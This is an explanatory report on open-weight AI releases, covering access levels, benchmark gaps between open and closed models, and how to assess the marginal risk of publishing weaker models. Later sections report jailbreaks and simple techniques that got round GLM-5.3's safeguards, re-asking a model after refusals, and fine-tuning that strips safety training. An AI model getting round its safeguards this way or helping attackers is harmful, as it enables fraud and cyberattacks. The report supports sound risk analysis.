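# Open-weight releases of large AI models, and the case for publishing weaker ones

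## What published weights let people do, and what they do not

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that uses them, they determine the output for any input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, runs the model on its own or a partner's machines, and lets customers send requests to it. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can get a working copy of the model, and the developer cannot take those copies back.

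*How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the software analyst firm RedMonk, starts its history with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-1 in 2018. It held back those of GPT-2 for nine months, partly over fears of spam and offensive output, and kept GPT-3 closed. It returned to open weights only in August 2025, with two models called gpt-oss. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have since become the main source of strong open-weight models. About half of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking in September 2026 were open in some form.

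### From base model to assistant

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training starts with pre-training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights over trillions of tokens so that it gets better at predicting the next one. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

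Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes how Moonshot pre-trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens and then post-trained it in several stages. The team generated many artificial examples of a model carrying out tasks, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in real and simulated environments and the training strengthens whatever worked.

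Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change its skills or behaviour. Much of post-training is fine-tuning by the developer, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model further. A developer can publish the base model, the assistant or both. It can also publish the base model and sell a closed product built on it, as NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, pointed out in a study that a 2023 presidential order required.

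### Running a downloaded model

Running a model takes more than the file of weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what is needed: the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. The user's software loads the weights into memory, the tokenizer turns the prompt into numbers, and the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. People who run the model themselves can see all of these probabilities, while a hosted service often returns only the chosen words.

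Memory is usually the first obstacle to running a large open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The hardware-rental company Vast.ai says in *Kimi K3* that these fill about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. It says a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips can run the model, but many teams could not afford to own one.

K3 does much less calculation per token than its file size suggests. Its designers divided much of the network into 896 blocks called experts, and for each token the model uses only 16 of them, plus two that are always on. That comes to 104 billion weights, under 4% of the total, according to a description on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. Engineers call these the active parameters ("parameter" is another word for weight), and their number largely determines the cost of running a model. Using only a few experts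 at a time does not reduce the memory needed by much, since the next token may need different ones.

Smaller models run on ordinary machines, and quantization, which stores each weight with less precision, shrinks a model further but lowers its quality somewhat. Models that fit on modest hardware are less capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the best models for each class of machine on a general index of ability. The best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) scored twenty-three points below.

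Using published weights also depends on having software that runs them properly. *Open weights are not open source*, a 2026 post on the blog point.free, says that a five-year-old workstation with enough memory can run a model of about 30 billion weights at reading speed, and that nearly all the difficulty is in the configuration. When Google published small helper models to speed up its Gemma 4, the standard version of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, could not convert them, so the blogger had to find an unfinished branch of a separate project. Wrong settings can also make the output slow or incoherent, and the user cannot easily tell whether the model or the setup is at fault. A badly packaged release may therefore look weaker than it is.

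### Four levels of access

OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* explains that a developer can open or restrict a model's code, data and weights separately. Openness therefore comes in degrees, and a table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, lists seven. Four are enough for most decisions about a release.

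| Level | What outsiders get | What they can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Answers through an app or a programming interface | Send requests and, with some developers, fine-tune on the developer's machines | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Open weights | Weights and the code to run them, under a licence that limits some uses | Run, study and alter the model within those limits | Llama 4 |
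| Open weights, permissive licence | The same files with few conditions | The same, with nearly any commercial use | Qwen 3.8, in its 27-billion-weight size |
| Fully open model | Weights, training data, training code and usually checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) | All of the above, and retrace or repeat the training | The Swiss national model, trained on public supercomputers |

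Models in the same family can have different licence terms. Alibaba released the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen 3.8 under the Apache licence, a standard licence for open-source software, and the 2.4-trillion-weight version under terms that restrict commercial use. Fully open models are rare. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the description of its training data that the accepted definition of open-source AI requires.

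### What people can do with the weights

People can run the model privately. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives healthcare and finance as fields where this matters, since the law or caution may rule out sending records to an outside company. A small enough model also works offline, and farmers in East Africa use one on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava leaves where there is no signal. Private use requires hardware and someone to maintain it. In a 2026 survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% named the cost of computing as a difficulty with open models, 24% named maintenance and 23% the complexity of deployment. Only 17% complained of poor performance. For many users, then, a model that is easy to run may be worth more than one that scores higher.

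Fine-tuning is the second large use. Developers adapt open-weight models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking for far less than it costs to train a model from scratch. Some closed models allow fine-tuning too, but their developers choose the available methods and set the price. To fine-tune downloaded weights, a user needs suitable training examples, the skill to use them, and enough computing power, which for the largest models again means a rack of expensive chips. The user also needs to test the result. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, warns that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. People can also use fine-tuning to remove the safeguards deliberately.

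With a model's weights, researchers can record the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer, change them, and see what happens to the output. Hosted services rarely permit this. Part of the work of AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, depends on this kind of access. The access has helped attackers as well as defenders. Withers (2024) noted in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that it seems to make especially strong ways of tricking a model easier to find. Studying a model this way requires specialists, and some questions require the training data as well. For example, to find out whether a model amplifies a bias or merely repeats it, a researcher has to compare the model's bias with that of the data.

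A downloaded model also stays the same. Companies that run closed models regularly retire old versions, and then nobody can repeat an experiment on those versions or keep a product running on them. The owner of a downloaded copy can still do both, as long as someone stores the files and keeps compatible software working. However, the copy doesn't improve unless someone updates it.

Finally, other companies can sell access. Inference providers, such as Together and Amazon's Bedrock service, run models on their own machines and charge for their use. They need data-centre hardware and a licence that allows resale. They bring models like Kimi K3 to people who could never run them themselves. Those people give up some of the privacy, though, because their text goes to the provider instead of the developer. On OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models, eight of the ten most used models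 by token count in August 2026 had open weights.

### What weights do not give

Nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone, because they are the end product of training and the developer usually does not release the training code, data or intermediate checkpoints. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the common definition of open source, regards this as the main shortcoming of open weights. Even with all of these materials, rebuilding a model is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million GPU hours, or about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

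The weights also do not show what the model was trained on, which makes copyright and privacy complaints hard to judge and the test scores used to compare models less trustworthy. If a test's questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and an outsider with only the weights has little chance of proving it.

Faults are difficult to repair for the same reason. A user who finds a bias or a dangerous skill can fine-tune against it, but cannot remove the documents that caused it and retrain the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective at preventing malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, although the model may also lose some useful knowledge.

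After publishing a model's weights, the developer does not see users' requests unless it has arranged to, whether they run the model on their own computers, on rented cloud machines or through an inference provider. It might agree on some monitoring with a provider, which at least knows which models its customers use, but no provider is involved when the model runs on a private machine. Similarly, a company can add hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-made to everything its own service produces, but it cannot make other people who run the model add them.

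The developer also cannot recall a model once its weights are published. Hugging Face and similar sites can remove the files, which stops many casual users, but copies remain on private disks and people can pass them on. The French company Mistral published Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. The operator of a closed service can fix a flaw for all users at once, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope that people switch. A developer that is unsure about publishing can wait, because it can still release the weights later.

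### How far the comparison with open-source software holds

News reports and companies often call open-weight models "open source", and the comparison is partly fair. People can use the models without depending on a supplier, adapt them to their needs and build new products on them, as many have done with open-source software.

People disagree about what counts as the "source" of an AI model. Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read and change, and a machine then translates it into a file that computers run. The blogger at point.free likened weights to that final file and concluded, "If you can't rebuild it, you can't fork it". A fork is an independent version of a program. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued similarly in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) that the training data is the source code of a neural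 network, so a definition of open-source AI that lets developers withhold data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative's definition lets developers withhold data that the law forbids them to share, provided they describe it in full. Schneier granted that the Initiative had a point about fields where such laws apply.

Marcus goes further in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, arguing that open weights have few of the advantages of open source. This seems too harsh, because people fine-tune weights every day, with far more success than anyone has in altering a finished program file, and they can self-host a model the same way they self-host software. The critics' point about transparency is stronger. Withers observed that opening ordinary software lets many readers find and repair its flaws, but that no one can read weights this way. Even experts can seldom trace a model's mistake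 to a particular group of numbers. Software users also worry mostly about outsiders exploiting a flaw in the program, while a capable model can be dangerous because of what its own operator asks it to do, and publishing the weights increases that danger.

Cornell computer scientist Yoav Artzi pointed out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that open-source software depends on volunteers, who give their time but spend little money. Training a model takes hardware and electricity that somebody has to pay for. Improvements are also harder to add to the original model. A programmer's correction can go into the shared program and reach everyone, but a fine-tuned model is normally a separate copy, and the original developer learns little from its use because it does not see the users' conversations. Researchers have tried merging several fine-tuned models into one, which may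 recover part of the lost benefit.

### Five properties and an open question

Kapoor and colleagues summed up the differences between open and closed models in five properties, each of which brings benefits and risks together:

1. Broader access. Anyone may obtain the weights, even where the developer meant to choose its users. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights soon leaked. Lack of skill or computing power can still keep people out.
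2. Greater customizability. Users can fine-tune a model, compress it or remove parts of it, and the same methods undo its safety training.
3. Local adaptation and inference. Users can alter and run the model on their own hardware, so that sensitive data stays where it is.
4. No way to withdraw access. The developer can stop further downloads from the sites that cooperate with it, and that is all.
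5. No way to monitor or moderate use, at least by default.

None of the five depends on how good the model is, so a weak model is as hard to recall as a strong one. Quality does affect how much anyone gains, because a hospital or a researcher who needs a private, adaptable model can now choose from the many that other developers have already published. On December 3, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models had taken to match closed models' earlier scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. By that measure, people who downloaded Ergo could have had a model almost three months closer to the frontier.

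Existing guidance helps only a little in deciding whether to publish a weaker model. Much of it focuses on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already pose. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework for assessing this risk, but they acknowledge that it does not weigh the risk against the benefits or count what is lost when a developer keeps a model private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the benefits of openness may outweigh the risks for models too weak to be dangerous. Many trailing models are probably that weak, but a model that duplicates a better one may offer hardly any benefits. The remaining questions are why a developer would publish a model when people can already download better ones, and what could be wrong with publishing it if it is unlikely to hurt anyone.

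## Establishing how far behind the model is

Whether a model is behind depends on which rival it is compared with, on what task and within what budget. Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, beat two leading closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week after the launch, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

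How far behind a model is depends on the user's budget as well as the task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that Kimi K3 cost about as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $1.04. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, cost $0.32, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04. A user with $0.10 to spend per task could afford only DeepSeek V4 Pro of these four, however well the others scored.

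### Choosing the rival

Most announcements and news stories compare a new model with the best closed one, which shows how far it is from the state of the art. In early December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 to 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), that was 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models. The index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. It consists mainly of English text, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so it would not measure the main strength of a model built for Swahili. Someone who needs the weights also cannot use a closed model, however good it is.

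The best open model is a more useful comparison when deciding whether to publish, because people can already download it. Nearly every release is behind by this measure, since only one model can be the best at a time.

Comparing models of similar size or running cost is fairer to small ones. On its page for *Kimi K3*, Artificial Analysis compares open models only within four size classes: up to 4 billion weights, 4 to 40 billion, 40 to 150 billion, and everything larger. The top class is broad enough to include both Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is as large as Kimi K3, and Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, which has 594 billion weights, 17 billion of them active. Kimi does about six times as much calculation per token as Inkling. A developer with a model like Inkling would learn more by comparing it with others that have a similar number of active weights.

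Some users also cannot choose freely among suppliers. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models in his newsletter Interconnects, says in *Podcast #21* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers want a good open model and worry about long-term dependence on China. Lambert also observes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and performance, which suggests that many users care where a model comes from. A release that trails the best Chinese open model can still be the best one an American agency is allowed to install.

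### When a model is dominated

A model is dominated if another downloadable model matches or beats it on every point a user cares about, including cost and licence. The four models below are hypothetical.

| Model | Coding score | Swahili score | Memory needed | Cost per task | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 70 | 40 | 600 GB | $0.09 | Allowed |
| Birch | 62 | 38 | 600 GB | $0.11 | Allowed |
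| Cedar | 55 | 35 | 60 GB | $0.02 | Allowed |
| Dogwood | 50 | 61 | 600 GB | $0.11 | Allowed |

Alder dominates Birch because it scores higher on both tests, costs less and needs no more memory. Nobody with access to Alder has a reason to download Birch. Cedar scores lower than Birch on both tests, but no model dominates it, since it is the only one that fits on a small machine. Dogwood is the worst at coding but the best choice for anyone working in Swahili.

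Birch's position also depends on the user. If Alder's licence prohibited commercial use, Birch would become the best downloadable coding model for a company, while a university researcher would still prefer Alder. The same would happen if the company's government banned Alder's developer as a supplier. Before a developer dismisses its model as dominated, it should ask who the users are and which models they are allowed to run. It should also ask how long its conclusion will hold, because a new release can make a useful model redundant within weeks.

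### A worked example: Amazon's Ergo

Amazon (2026) published Ergo on December 1 with a table of twelve tests, seven rival open models and five closed ones. Three of the tests are private and use tasks from Amazon's own businesses. These are some of the results, with higher scores better:

| Test | Kind of task | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
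| DeepSWE | Coding | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office work | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
| AI SWE (private) | Coding | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (private) | Long coding tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

Ergo beats Opus 5.5 on two of the twelve tests in the table, DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, and its lead on AutomationBench-AA is half a point. It is 40 points behind on Terminal-Bench Science, and its deficit is especially large on the longest tasks. Someone who read only the DeepSWE row would wrongly conclude that Ergo had overtaken Opus 5.5.

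Ergo does much better against open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is ahead of it on eight of the twelve tests, but Ergo beats each of the other six open models on at least eleven. Ergo also has fewer than half as many weights as Kimi, though, and is faster and somewhat cheaper to run.

Three of Ergo's four wins over Kimi are on Amazon's private tests. Amazon considers these its most objective measure because it kept their data out of training, which rules out memorised answers. But Amazon chose the tasks and probably had similar work in mind when it trained Ergo, so the tests may favour Ergo over its rivals. Ergo's 20-point deficit to Opus 5.5 on AI SWE is easier to believe, since Amazon had no reason to make a competitor look better.

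Independent rankings largely agree. Lambert put Ergo at about 38 on the Intelligence Index, below Kimi and above Inkling 2 Small, which had been the top American open model. The Agent Arena Index combines users' experience with task results from millions of sessions. EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reported that Ergo came first among American open models on that index, fourth among all open models and 32nd overall. Ergo was only four points ahead of Inkling, which did better in general chat. The two may therefore be closer in everyday use than on hard coding tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Amazon had measured 46.2 for Ergo and 12.9 for Inkling.

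On this evidence, Ergo was the best open model for coding available from an American supplier in early December 2026, but it was well behind the closed models and behind at least one Chinese open model.

### The gap in months

Analysts often express the gap between open and closed models as the time since a closed model first reached the open model's current score. The main estimates from 2026 come from the research group Epoch AI, CAISI (2026), and Raschka, whose figures for December appeared earlier. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and later published an *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, separated public tests, whose questions anyone can read, from private ones.

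| Estimate | What it covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open model on each day, many tests combined | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, May 2026 | Nine public tests | 4–6 |
| The same analysis | Eight private tests | 8–10 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 |
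| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general index | 3 |

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, its Capabilities Index. For each day, it took the best open model so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from resampled test results, and it counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This generous rule gives a lag of four months. Requiring the open model's central score to be strictly higher would give six. The choice of rule matters because the margins of error can be wide. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a margin of error from 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from that November (153.5).

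CAISI uses a method from school testing called item response theory. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a one-half chance of solving it. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. DeepSeek V4 Pro was close in ability to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

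Much of the disagreement between the estimates comes from the choice of tests. Epoch AI acknowledged that its estimate of four months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models. The LessWrong analysis, in contrast, may overstate the gap. It records when an open and a closed model first passed each score, and the first to pass is often a model that got lucky. Testers usually run more closed models, so closed models get more chances at a lucky score.

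The lag also depends on which ability is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI put the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). For this reason, Lambert argued in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that a single number hides which abilities people are comparing.

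A lag in months also does not show how much better the newest closed model is. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 was already at 60. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out this difference. A lag does not predict when an open model will match Fable 5 either, because the lag for a given score is known only once an open model reaches that score.

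A fair estimate for late 2026 is that the best open model is three to six months behind on public tests. The lag is probably longer on private tests and cyber tasks, perhaps six to ten months, though most of that evidence predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. A typical open model is further behind, and Raschka put Ergo's lag at nearly six months.

### Open models in autumn 2026

Chinese developers led the open models throughout the autumn, but the gap narrowed. In mid-October Lambert wrote that without two new American models, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Inkling 2 Small and Ergo came out in the following weeks. Amazon's table includes two tests of professional work for which it took every score from independent leaderboards:

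| Model | Developer's country | AutomationBench-AA | Briefcase-AA (rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 73.3 | 1672 |
| Ergo | United States | 70.0 | 1615 |
| GLM 5.3 | China | 62.2 | 1498 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 57.8 | 1347 |
| Muse Spark Open | United States | 49.7 | 1281 |
| Beam | United States | 48.5 | 976 |
| Inkling 2 Small | United States | 45.6 | 1527 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | United States | 3.0 | 879 |

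The top two places are the same on both tests, but the order below them is less certain. Inkling is seventh on one test and third on the other. Mistral Large 4 is ahead of Muse Spark Open on both tests, although Lambert had called Muse Spark Open smarter. The table omits two strong Chinese models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists both among the models that Kimi had just overtaken on the Intelligence Index.

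Mistral Large 4 trails two Chinese models and an American one on both tests, but it is the only candidate in the table for a European organisation that wants a European supplier.

### How comparisons go wrong

Developers run most of the tests they publish, and small choices in how a test is run change the results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had written for them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro at 65.7, Artificial Analysis at 67.2 and Amazon at 63.3. That 3.9-point spread can arise without anyone cheating. In Amazon's own tests on DeepSWE, Ergo led Opus 5.5 by three points, which is less than that spread and too little to support a claim that one model is better.

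A score that only the developer has reported deserves particular caution. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in October, before it released the weights, so nobody outside the company could check them yet (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even after a release, the published model may differ from the one the developer tested, as happened with Meta's Llama 4 on a popular leaderboard. Independent testers can make mistakes too, for example by running the model with the wrong settings. To rule this out, CAISI reproduced one of the developer's published scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and two for GLM-5.2.

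A developer can also make a model look better by leaving out stronger rivals or comparing it with last year's closed models. Amazon's bar charts leave out Fable 5.2, although the full table includes it. The DeepSWE chart shows Ergo in second place, but it would be third if Fable 5.2 were included. A reader can check for such omissions by comparing the chart with the full table, then with an independent leaderboard from the same week.

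The choice of tests can mislead even more. On the tests that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was level with closed models about two months old, whereas CAISI, which had committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, put it eight months behind. Some tests also hardly separate models, so a weak model can look competitive on them. On GDPval-AA, another test of professional work in Amazon's table, Fable 5.2 scored lower than six of the eight open models, and all thirteen models were within about twelve points of each other.

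A model trained on test material usually scores lower on private tests than on public ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. GPT-5.5 did about equally well on both, so PortBench is not simply a harder test. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 on the public test's answers, but it may instead have trained it heavily on similar public problems, or the model may be worse at translating programs from one language to another, which is what PortBench tests. Whatever the cause, the private score is a better guide to how the model will handle unfamiliar work.

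A model can also get a high score by using many tokens, which the user has to pay and wait for. In 2025 Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used 140 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, more than any other model tested, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*. The price per token does not show how much a task will cost. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini per output token and more expensive per new input token, and its cost per solved task ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher, depending on the test. If an announcement gives scores without the tokens, time or cost per task, the model may be more expensive to use than it appears. CAISI limits the advantage of using more tokens by giving every model the same token budget in its agent tests, which is one reason its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

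## Testing what the release adds to existing risk

A model may be quite capable of helping a criminal and still pose almost no marginal risk, because the criminal can already download a better one. To estimate marginal risk, a developer compares a situation in which its model is available with one in which it is not.

### Six steps, applied to phishing

Kapoor and colleagues based their framework on threat modelling, a method from computer security. The framework has six steps, which a developer goes through separately for each kind of misuse. One such misuse is spear phishing, in which a scammer sends a message tailored to one victim, such as a fake request from the victim's manager.

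1. Identify the threat. The developer writes down who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone scammer and a government spy agency work differently, so each needs its own entry.
2. Establish the existing risk. Scammers sent such messages long before language models existed, and they can now write them with models that are already public. The developer estimates how much of this would happen anyway.
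3. List the existing defences. Email services filter out suspicious messages, operating systems warn about dangerous links, and the law punishes fraud.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The developer checks whether the new model's messages fool more people, or cost less to produce, than messages from existing models. Many filters work equally well whether a person or a machine wrote the text, so better prose may not help the scammer much.
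5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk. Email companies can improve their filters, perhaps with the help of the same model.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The developer may be assuming that filters will keep up, or that running the model will not become much cheaper.

For most trailing models, the marginal risk is probably close to zero. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe pointed out that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for a few years, and that these tools have not transformed how attackers work. Another model that writes equally convincing emails is unlikely to change that.

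Researchers often skip steps. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven misuse studies and found six incomplete. For example, a 2023 spear-phishing study by Hazell did not cover existing defences or evidence of marginal risk. Such a study may be right about what a model can do without showing that publishing the model makes people less safe.

The answer also depends heavily on the type of misuse. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because defenders could run the same searches. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models let unskilled people make such images of a specific person, many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, and victims had few defences. Even a model far from the frontier can therefore do serious harm. But now that such image models are public, releasing another of the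 same quality adds much less risk than releasing the first did.

### Risk and benefit as differences

The comparison can be written as a subtraction:

marginal risk = E[harm if the developer publishes] − E[harm if it does not]

E stands for expected value, the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 billion in damage counts as $1 million.

The subtraction becomes simpler if each attacker uses whichever tool works best for them. Let hᵢ(m) be the expected harm that attacker i would do with tool m. Publishing a new model then adds

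Σᵢ max(0, hᵢ(new model) − hᵢ(best existing tool)).

An attacker who already has something better adds nothing to this sum. Suppose Alder, one of the hypothetical models from the previous section, is public, and the developers of Birch and Cedar are deciding whether to publish them. Alder and Birch need a server to run, while Cedar runs on a single workstation. The losses below are invented.

| Scammers | Number | Yearly loss each causes now | With Birch | With Cedar |
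|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs with a server | 10 | $500,000, using Alder | $450,000 | $400,000 |
| Lone scammers with a workstation | 1,000 | $3,000, writing by hand | Cannot run it | $5,000 |

The scammers cause $8 million in total losses a year. Publishing Birch would not change this total, because the gangs would keep using Alder and the lone scammers cannot run Birch. Cedar is weaker than Birch, but publishing it would add $2 million in losses, because it would let each of the thousand lone scammers steal another $2,000.

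Birch is a dominated model, and in practice the marginal risk of such a model is near zero but not exactly zero. For example, the publicity around its release might give a few people the idea of using AI for fraud.

The same formula gives the marginal benefit if we replace the scammers with hospitals and the harm with useful work. A hospital with a server keeps using Alder, a small clinic with a workstation gains from Cedar, and nobody gains from Birch. If Birch's developer argues that the model is harmless because everyone already has Alder, the developer cannot also take credit for everything people could do with Birch.

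Risk and benefit shrink by different amounts, though, because honest users obey rules that criminals ignore. A licence condition or a ban on Alder's developer would lead companies to choose Birch, but a fraudster would use Alder anyway. A trailing model that fills such a gap can bring a benefit with hardly any added risk. Safeguards can have the opposite effect, because an attacker may prefer a weaker model that agrees to help with a crime over a stronger one that refuses, while an honest user loses little from the refusal. A developer should therefore check twice whether its model is dominated, once from its users' point of view and once from an attacker's.

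It is also hard to decide what counts as an existing tool. Closed models belong in the comparison only to the extent that attackers can use them in practice. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request) in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But developers of closed models can fix these weaknesses, and Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely much on services where dedicated teams watch for misuse. A developer that compares its open model with the best closed one as though criminals could use both equally freely will underestimate the risk its release adds.

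### How a weaker model can still add risk

A weaker model can appeal to attackers because it is cheaper to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on attacks against a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got further, but at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make nearly forty attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. Extra attempts help most when failure has no consequences, such as when an attacker searches published code for flaws on a private machine. They help less if the model lacks a skill that the attack requires, since every attempt may then fail.

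A model can also be strong in one dangerous field while trailing overall. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the results that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3, a model it announced in August 2026. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in source code, slightly ahead of the closed models Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 42.3%, behind older closed models. Its hacking results were also uneven, with 54.4% against Mythos 5's 78.0% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks on well-protected software. CAISI had found a smaller gap between overall and cyber ability in GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cyber skills. A general index is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe to publish,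 and the developer has to test each dangerous field separately.

An attacker might also choose a lower-scoring model because its safeguards are weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Anthropic's models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also met few obstacles when it tested earlier open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, so the testers asked again.

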